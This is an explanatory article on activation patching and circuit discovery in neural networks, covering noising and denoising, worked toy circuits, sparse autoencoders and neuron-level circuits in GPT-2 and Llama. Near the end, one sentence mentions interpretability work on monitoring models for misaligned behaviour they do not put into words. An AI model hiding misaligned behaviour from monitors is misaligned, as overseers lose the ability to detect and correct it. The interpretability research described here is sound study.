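# Finding circuits in neural networks by patching components and measuring the effect

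## Circuits, components and what a patch is

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers can read every weight and record every number the network computes on a given input. But there are millions or billions of these numbers, and nothing marks which ones matter for the behaviour.

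Activation patching is the standard experiment for narrowing down which parts of a network belong to a circuit. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the output of a chosen part with the value that part had on a different input, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the network's answer changes, the chosen part affected it. How much more the researcher can conclude depends on the network's wiring, the choice of inputs and what "belonging" to a circuit is taken to mean.

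### The transformer as a graph

Most circuit research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

What happens in between is easiest to follow in the description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token starts out as a vector, its embedding. Attention layers and MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) then take turns. Each computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. After three layers it is simply

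embedding + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + Attn₃ + MLP₃

where each term is the output of one attention or MLP layer at that position. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how strongly each position draws on itself and on earlier positions. The head then reads information from the residual stream at the heavily weighted positions, transforms it, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to produce its output. The results of the nonlinear function are the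 activations of the layer's neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 MLP layers and 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 attention layers.

Seen this way the network is a graph. The components are its nodes, and an edge runs from one component to another wherever the output of the one reaches the input of the other. Because every output goes into a common sum, edges are plentiful. A head in layer 2 connects directly to the MLP of its own layer, to every head and MLP in layers 3 to 12 and to the logits, and it also reaches most of these by roundabout routes through other components. The wiring diagram alone therefore rules out very little. (This description leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each component reads it, which complicates the additive picture somewhat.)

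### What a circuit consists of

The current use of "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons, often just one. They did not always treat single neurons as features because some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One of their circuits builds curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curve at a certain angle, from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. The strong positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation are arranged in the shape of the curve,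 so a person can see from the weights how the circuit detects it.

For language models, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defined a circuit more coarsely, as a subgraph of the network that is responsible for some behaviour and whose nodes are whole components such as attention heads. Researchers can therefore patch a head without first working out which directions in its output mean something. But a head's output vector can hold several pieces of information at once, so we can know that the head belongs to the circuit without knowing which of them the behaviour depends on.

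Both definitions remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), allows either components or features as nodes. It also distinguishes circuits for a task, which researchers find by averaging over a dataset of prompts, from circuits for a single prompt. The two can differ because a component can affect the output on one prompt but have little average effect across the dataset.

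### The workflow, with one sentence

The recurring example from here on is a sentence from Wang and colleagues: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, they found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

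1. **Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it.** Here the behaviour is ranking Mary above John, and the number is the logit difference, the logit for Mary minus the logit for John.

2. **Write matched prompts.** The clean prompt is the sentence above. A corrupted prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. The two have the same length and grammar and differ in one word. That is deliberate, because a patch can only register what differs between them. A head that does no more than mark the next word as a name should have much the same activation on both prompts, and swapping one value for the other will do nothing. Good pairs take effort to write. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, blame this step for keeping circuit research largely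 confined to a standard set of tasks.

3. **Guess a circuit.** The guess can be very loose at first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps through components one at a time in search of ideas, from confirmatory patching, which replaces many components at once to test a definite proposal. They advise starting with the residual stream at each layer and position, and moving to finer units once it is clear where to look.

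4. **Run the network three times.** Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the usual version. In the clean run, the experimenter saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the experimenter records the output. In the patched run, the network processes the corrupted prompt again, except that the chosen component's activation gives way to the saved clean one, and everything downstream responds to the new value. This direction is denoising; the reverse, noising, puts corrupted values into a clean run and can give a different verdict on the same component.

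5. **Measure the change** in the logit difference, averaged over many pairs of prompts.

6. **Decide** whether the component belongs. One patch is thin evidence for this. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for a pattern of results before anyone speaks of strong evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples that played no part in the search.

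### The scaled effect

A raw change in logit difference is hard to compare across prompts, so researchers usually scale it:

scaled effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. A scaled effect of zero means the patch did not change the logit difference, and one means it fully restored the clean value. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, where the right answer is John. Patching one head brings it to −1.4. The scaled effect is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 2.1 / 7 = 0.3. The network still ranks John above Mary, but the patch has moved the logit difference 30% of the way from its corrupted value to its clean one.

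The effect can fall outside the range from zero to one. If the patched run had given −4.2, the effect would be −0.1, and the clean activation would have pushed the network further from Mary. Barez and colleagues add that the fraction becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, because the denominator is then nearly zero. The effects of all the components also need not add up to one. When a late head passes on the result of an early head, patching either one can restore the same part of the difference, so an effect of 0.3 can't be read as a component's share of the total.

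Ablation, which is closely related to patching, replaces an activation with zero, with the component's average over a reference set of inputs, or with its value on a random other input. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suggested that this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset. Using the average avoids this problem but preserves whatever the reference inputs have in common. If every sentence in the reference set requires a name, a head's average output can still indicate that a name belongs there, but not which one.

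### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for what a patch measures come from a statistical method called causal mediation analysis. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in language models. The paper uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so part of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin. In a network, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug and a component corresponds to the aspirin.

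- The total effect is the change in the output when the prompt changes and the whole network responds.
- The direct effect is the change in the output when the prompt changes but the experimenter holds the component at its original value.
- The indirect effect is the change in the output when the prompt stays as it was and only the component takes the value it would have had under the other prompt.

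Patching a single component measures an indirect effect. Vig and colleagues note that this experiment has a great advantage over a drug trial, because the same sentence can be run through the same network with and without the patch, while a patient can't be observed both with and without the drug.

Wang and colleagues use "direct" in a second sense, where a head's direct effect on the logits is the part of its influence that does not pass through other heads. In the terms above, this is still part of the indirect effect through the head. Measuring it alone requires path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen edges.

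### Three meanings of "belongs to the circuit"

Suppose a head has a scaled effect of 0.3. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on which of three claims one is making.

**Membership by effect** means changing the head's activation changes the output on the inputs tested. **Membership by need** means the head is part of a set of components that suffices for the behaviour, and the set does worse without it. **Membership by role** means the head carries a stated piece of information in a stated algorithm. Wang and colleagues give such an algorithm for the Mary and John sentence: find all the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. A claim of membership by role would be that the head signals the repetition of John.

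A patching effect is direct evidence only that a component belongs to a circuit in the sense of affecting the behaviour. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly classes activation patching as a test of whether a component causally supports a behaviour, and treats claims about a separate high-level model of the computation as another class. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate the limit with a model that refuses harmful requests. If replacing some activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

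Whether a circuit needs a component depends on the other components in it. Patching one component leaves the others free to respond as they normally would, so it doesn't show how a proposed circuit performs on its own. To test that, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure what the remaining components can do. A head with an effect of 0.3 might turn out to be dispensable because the circuit contains another route to the answer. The threshold for sufficiency is also somewhat arbitrary. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. A researcher who requires 80% may have to include components that another researcher, who accepts 60%, can leave out. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest set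 that works.

Deciding membership by role requires prompts for which rival explanations predict different results. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" changes both which name is repeated and whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause, so a head that recorded either fact could produce the same effect of 0.3. One of the corruptions Heimersheim and Nanda list can help distinguish the two. It reverses the opening names and leaves everything else alone: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still Mary. We can then patch the head's activation from this prompt into the original sentence. If the head records that the repeated name is John, nothing should change. If it records that the repeated name is the first of the two, the patched network should treat Mary as the repeated name and shift towards John.

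## What one patch implies in small networks with known wiring

In a network of two or three components with a known formula, we can work out the result of every patch by hand and check it against the wiring. This helps us tell misleading results from informative ones, which is hard in a real network because nobody knows beforehand what a patch should show.

### AND, OR and average units

Take a unit with two inputs, a and b, that both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The unit's output stands for the behaviour. We can build the unit in three ways:

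- The AND unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1.
- The OR unit computes min(a + b, 1), which is 1 if at least one input is 1.
- The average unit computes (a + b)/2.

All of them output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising a sets it to 0 in the clean run, where b is still 1. Denoising a sets it to 1 in the corrupted run, where b is still 0. These are the outputs after each patch:

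| Unit | Noise a | Noise b | Denoise a | Denoise b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each unit's row repeats one number because every patch leaves one input at 1 and the other at 0. The measured effect also depends on the output before the patch. The AND unit outputs 0 after any of these patches, which is a total loss in noising, where it started at 1, and no change in denoising, where it started at 0. So noising finds both inputs of the AND unit and denoising misses both. For the OR unit, noising misses both inputs and denoising finds both. Each input of the average unit shows half the full effect in either direction.

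Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR circuits to argue that noising and denoising are not symmetric. A researcher who only noises would conclude that neither input of the OR unit matters, even though the two inputs fully determine its output. (Where they describe noising the OR circuit, they write "denoising" by mistake; the arithmetic above gives the intended result.)

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Removing one throw at a time therefore identifies no cause, because the bottle still breaks. Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or inserting it produces the behaviour. Under this rule, both inputs of every unit in the table count as causes.

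The gap between the two directions is informative in its own right. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the drop from noising a component equals the rise from denoising it plus an interaction term:

interaction = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

Each word stands for the output of that run. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND unit, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR unit, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the average. A positive interaction means the component has more effect when the rest of the network is in its clean state, and a negative interaction means it has less. The interaction is zero if the component has the same activation on both prompts, or if its effect simply adds to the effects of everything else.

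Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this logic in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to sort connections in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They labelled a connection AND if only noising picked it out, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER (a plain sum, much like the average unit) if both did. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if losing one input already disables the unit. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection changed little, but this is almost true by definition, since noising had not picked those connections out.

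The labels also depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections are wrongly labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the same number of connections in both searches. ADDER units contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's remark that several causes of one effect in a neural network will often add up instead of being truly redundant.

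### A component that never changes

Now let the output be s × a, where s is a support neuron that equals 1 on every prompt. Transformers contain such products because an attention head multiplies the information at a position by the weight it gives that position. The clean output is 1 × 1 = 1 and the corrupted output is 1 × 0 = 0.

Setting s to zero in the clean run gives 0 × 1 = 0, which destroys the behaviour. Patching in s from the corrupted prompt replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output stays at 1. Denoising s or replacing it with its average also has no effect.

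*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that ablating a component can do damage, and this distinction explains the disagreement. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts a replacement value that misleads later components or puts them in a state that never came up in training. The support neuron holds no information about the input, so zeroing it deletes nothing and all the damage comes from spoofing. No replacement value is neutral. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to write something in its place.

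The support neuron is an extreme case of the constant offset that Wang and colleagues suspected of making their zero ablations noisy. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports what looks like a real case in a transformer trained on number sequences. The first-layer heads seemed to contribute little more than a constant, and replacing their outputs with averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

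Whether s belongs to the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. A full account of the arithmetic has to include s, because the output is a product and s is one of the factors, but an explanation of why the two prompts get different answers can leave it out. Zeroing and patching give different results because they address different questions, and a researcher who reports only one of them should state which question it addresses.

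### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

In Heimersheim and Nanda's main worked example, an imaginary transformer completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a chain of two components. Attention head L0H0 (layer 0, head 0) copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Neuron L1N42, in the next layer, acts as an AND, responding to the combination of the two words and raising the logit for "Prize". No other component in the network matters. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

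We can treat the neuron as an AND unit, ReLU(h + p − 1), where h is 1 if the head delivers "Nobel" and p is 1 if the word at the neuron's own position is "Peace". Corrupting either word's embedding, the head or the neuron changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds all four. Restoring only the head leaves p = 0, and restoring only the embedding of "Peace" leaves h = 0. The output stays at 0 in both cases, so denoising finds only the neuron.

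Restoring the neuron is enough because its saved activation comes from the clean run, where both words were present, and already includes the result of the head's copying. In the corrupted run the head still passes on a random word, but the patch overwrites the only number that depended on it. In any network, a clean activation from a late layer carries the results of clean earlier layers, so denoising it can restore the answer while important earlier components stay corrupted. The neuron is sufficient in this sense even though it could not have produced "Prize" without the head.

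Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two narrower sets of corrupted prompts, one that replaces only "Nobel" and one that replaces only "Peace". Working through the same formula gives these outputs after denoising:

| Denoised component | Both words replaced | Only "Nobel" replaced | Only "Peace" replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head L0H0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Embedding of "Peace" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron L1N42 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

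The head has the same function in every column, but the effect of patching it depends on which words are missing. When only "Nobel" is missing, restoring the head completes the pair because "Peace" is already there. Patching has no effect when only "Peace" is missing, since the head's output is the same on both prompts.

Patching single connections (path patching) shows another asymmetry. In the corrupted run, it is enough to restore the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then computes its clean output and passes it on. If we instead start from the clean run and corrupt every connection into the head and the neuron except those we protect, we must also protect the connection from the head to the neuron, or the head's output never arrives. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe a successful denoising patch as evidence of a cross-section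 of the circuit, a set of points that together carry all the missing information. A successful noising patch is evidence that a component is part of the circuit, but not that it could restore anything by itself.

### Necessary and sufficient for what?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) follows the usual reading, in which a drop under noising indicates that a component is necessary and a recovery under denoising indicates that it is sufficient. Both terms implicitly apply only to the prompts tested and to the state of the rest of the network during the test.

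In the OR unit, whether a is necessary depends on the state of b. Noising a doesn't change the output while b is intact, so a is not necessary. But if b is already noised, noising a brings the output to 0, so a is necessary. If we noise a first, b becomes the necessary one instead. Sufficiency also depends on the other components. In the product s × a, denoising a restores the whole output only because s equals 1 in the corrupted run too. In a large network, every such result depends on many components that have the same values on both prompts, so the experiment never tests them.

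Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest this is a practical concern. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts of the Mary and John type, in which the corrupted prompt repeats no name. Restoring head L9H9 of GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any of the model's 144 heads. Corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth.

Noising and denoising ranked the heads in nearly the same order when the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, with a rank correlation of 0.919 (1 would be the identical order). With the prompts that had no repeated name, the correlation fell to 0.509. The effect of corrupting a head also depended on the state of other heads. Corrupting head L10H7, which pushes towards the wrong name, improved the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when head L8H6 was disabled.

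L9H9 has a negative interaction term, as an input to an OR unit would. The sign alone is not enough to conclude that a particular head duplicates it. Three heads that earlier work had classed as backups for L9H9 and its group also had negative terms, but ablating that group hardly changed their effects.

### Acting through a component or alongside it

Even when patching has a clear effect in both directions, it may not reveal how the components are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast mediation, where A affects the output C through B, with amplification, where A affects C directly while B reads from A and boosts the signal. Patching one component at a time will identify both A and B as important in either case.

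Suppose A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and B copies A. The table also includes a case where another component, D, copies A. The clean output is 1 in every row.

| Wiring | Noise A | Noise B | Noise only the connection from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation by B: C = B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mediation by B and D: C = (B + D)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Amplification: C = (A + B)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

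If we knew that B was the only possible mediator, the size of its effect would show which wiring the network has, since noising B would destroy the output under mediation but only halve it under amplification. In a real network, there may always be another mediator, D. With D present, noising A or B has exactly the same effect as under amplification. Denoising doesn't help either, because restoring A gives 1 and restoring B gives 0.5 under both wirings. Corrupting only the direct connection distinguishes the two wirings.

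This matters most for claims about a component's role. Someone who mistakes amplification for mediation will credit B with carrying information that also reaches the output without B.

### Exploratory and confirmatory patching

For exploratory patching, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ narrowly, because this makes it easier to see what each component tracks. Narrow differences also offset the tendency of denoising to find too few components and of noising to find too many. In the Nobel example, denoising found the head only when the corrupted prompts kept "Peace".

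Confirmatory patching requires a wide range of prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. Barez and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is corrupted, and necessary if ablating the circuit degrades the behaviour.

Suppose someone proposes that a is the whole circuit and b is irrelevant. To test whether a is sufficient, we noise b and keep a. The AND unit drops to 0 and the average unit to 0.5, which shows that the proposed circuit is incomplete. The OR unit stays at 1, so the incomplete circuit passes. To test whether a is necessary, we noise a and keep b. The OR unit still outputs 1, which shows that something outside the proposed circuit can produce the behaviour. The AND unit drops to 0, so the incomplete circuit passes.

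Chen and colleagues derive two general results. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs every input of each AND and ADDER unit but only one input of each OR unit. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage also needs every input of each ADDER unit, but it needs every input of each OR unit and only one input of each AND unit.

A researcher who explores and confirms by noising alone can therefore end up with only one of an OR's two inputs. The sweep finds neither a nor b, so both are left out of the circuit. The sufficiency test then fails because it corrupts both. Adding a to the circuit makes the test pass, and no result so far gives the researcher a reason to look for b.

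## Patching single neurons and learned features

Patching an attention head does not show which information in its output vector the behaviour depends on. A neuron's activation is a single number, and changing it only changes how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Patching neurons should therefore give more specific results than patching heads if single neurons are sensible units, which researchers have disagreed about for years.

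### Gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig and colleagues patched single neurons to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

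Computing the indirect effect of one neuron takes three steps:

1. Run "The man said that" and save the neuron's activation at the word "man".
2. Run "The nurse said that", but set the same neuron at the word "nurse" to the saved value.
3. Divide the new ratio by 0.14 and subtract 1.

For example, if the patch raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. Vig and colleagues averaged indirect effects over sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions.

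They used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that represents the profession at a given layer, starting with the word's embedding. This is a coordinate of the residual stream, not the activation of an MLP neuron.

In GPT-2 small, patching the 4% of neurons with the largest individual effects changed the ratio as much as patching all of them. Of those neurons, 57% were in the embedding or the first layer. Some of this follows from the design of the experiment, because "nurse" and "man" first differ in the embedding, and replacing the whole embedding is the same as typing the other word.

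The individual effects also summed to much less than the joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the sum was 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another, but the metric contributes to the gap, because changes in a ratio multiply. If each of 100 neurons raised the ratio by 4%, their effects would sum to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 50. The same caution applies to their finding that the effects of attention heads, unlike those of neurons, nearly sum to the joint effect. They tested the heads on other sentences, where the total effects were around 1 or smaller and multiplication makes much less difference.

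### From neurons to learned features

Neurons like the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1 are called polysemantic because they seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. Language models appeared to have many of them. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons.

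The measured effect of patching a polysemantic neuron is still correct for the pair of prompts tested. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural nouns and legal language. If two prompts differ only in whether a noun is plural, patching the neuron from one to the other changes only its response to the plural. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the neuron responds only to plurals and has no effect on legal text. A separate problem is that if superposition spreads a concept over many neurons, patching any one of them may have only a small effect.

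Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to solve both problems. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of learned features:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + error

Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activation f that depends on the input, and b is a constant. The SAE usually has many more features than x has coordinates, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time, in the hope that each will stand for one concept. To patch a feature, a researcher changes its activation and keeps the other terms fixed. If f₁ is 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, denoising the feature adds 3d₁ to the corrupted vector. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a 2023 summary of this work, reports that artificially activating a feature changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

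A transcoder is a variant that imitates a computation instead of rewriting a single vector. It usually takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output from a few active features (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). Researchers can then trace which features of one layer feed into which features of the next.

The error term is the main weakness of both methods. It contains whatever the features fail to capture, so a behaviour can depend on information that no feature patch changes. Dropping the error and running the model on the reconstruction alone changes the model's output before any patching. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.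 A circuit of features needs SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

### Attribution graphs and a check in the original model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew attribution graphs using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. To compute these contributions, the researchers built a replacement model in which features stand in for the MLP layers. They held the remaining nonlinear steps, such as the attention patterns, at their values on that prompt, so that each contribution was a simple product and the contributions could be added up.

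The graph therefore describes the replacement model. To test whether it also describes the original, the Anthropic team suppressed or activated groups of features in the original model and compared the new output with what the graph predicted. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the graph is right that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, suppressing the Texas features should make the model output the capital of some other state.

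When such a prediction comes true, it supports the role that group of features has in the graph, but it doesn't confirm every edge. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that weights between features can be particularly misleading, because a large weight can join two features that never interact in practice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens.

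Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components, but has shifted over the past year towards work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words.

### Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether learned features were necessary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons, on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" rather than "has". They used gradients to estimate each neuron's importance on 300 pairs of prompts. To test the result on 40 further pairs, they kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced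 the activations of all the others with averages.

About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. When Arora and colleagues averaged out only those 200, the preference fell almost as far as when they averaged out every MLP neuron. The count treats one neuron at two word positions as two neurons. It also excludes attention heads, which worked normally throughout. Only heads can move information from the subject to the position before the verb, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism of agreement.

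The result depended on measuring MLP activations rather than MLP outputs. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which makes the network more likely to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons. The layer's second matrix then spreads each neuron's contribution over nearly every output coordinate, so capturing it takes many coordinates. Vig and colleagues patched coordinates that come after this step, so their results are weak evidence about MLP neurons.

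With an older importance score, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, but a newer gradient-based score eliminated the difference. The advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs also held in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

For sentences like the one about the secretaries, Arora and colleagues also looked at what the selected neurons respond to. At the subject and the word after it, they mostly found neurons in the middle layers that track whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they found neurons in the final layers that track the verb's form. Some neurons fit this pattern well, such as L17/N4140, which responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others had automatically generated descriptions with no obvious connection to the task. For example, the description of one of the highest-scoring neurons at the subject was about production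 processes. Either the description misses part of what that neuron does, or the neuron contributes both to agreement and to something unrelated. These two possibilities can't be distinguished from its importance score.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment with neurons instead of learned features, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 high-scoring neurons for the question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, which they named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories of learned features that Anthropic had found in a different model.

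They tested the groups by steering, which multiplies the activations of a set of neurons by a number α. They selected one value of α between −4 and 4 for each group. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' names. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. There are at least three possible reasons:

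- The model may not need the word "state" here. "Capital" and "Dallas" might be enough to lead to Austin.
- Other neurons may carry the same information.
- The method that selected the neurons may have credited them for something else. For this experiment it scored neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that raises all five equally gets a high score without affecting which of them comes first.

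The experiment does not distinguish between these, but it shows that a group of neurons with a high importance score and a fitting description may not affect the answer.

Because of the same scoring method, Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand. These were active on every dataset and at many word positions, so they did not seem specific to the task. They resemble the support neuron s in the product s × a. The Dallas question had no matched prompt, so the method compared each activation with zero. A neuron with the same activation on every input could therefore score highly, though it would have scored zero with matched prompts.

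One neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079, stood out. Its automatic description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues steered this neuron alone on 50 questions of the Dallas type, with α from 0 to 2. On most questions, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

### Steering a neuron and patching it

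Steering and patching both overwrite an activation, and for one neuron on one prompt they can be the same operation. If L23/N8079 had an activation of 2 on the original prompt and 0.5 on a matched one, patching in the second value would be the same as steering with a multiplier of α = 0.25. Setting α to 0 is zero ablation, and setting it to 1 changes nothing.

Patching and steering differ in where the new value comes from. A patch uses a value the neuron had on another prompt, so its effect shows how much the difference between the two prompts matters through that neuron. In steering, the researcher chooses the value. At α = −4, an activation of 2 becomes −8, which the neuron may never produce on any text. The model's response to −8 shows how later components handle an extreme input, which may have little to do with how the model normally answers. Arora and colleagues kept α between 0 and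 2 for L23/N8079, which makes that result easier to interpret than the results for the groups.

Patching and steering differ even more when applied to a group of neurons. Patching gives each neuron its own new value, so some will rise while others fall, whereas steering multiplies all their values by the same number. A group whose neurons change in different directions between two prompts could therefore show a clear effect from patching and none from steering, or the reverse.

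Steering can also succeed with a neuron the model wasn't using. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and find that these vectors steer models about as well as vectors from trained methods. But a researcher can add a neuron's vector on a prompt where the neuron is inactive. If the output changes, that shows the vector can influence the behaviour, but not that the neuron produced it on that prompt.

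### Do most neurons have one job?

Cammarata, one of the people who first made the case against neurons, now disputes it. He co-authored the 2020 paper that presented the cat and car neuron and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

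In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" in his estimates. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He adds that the figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

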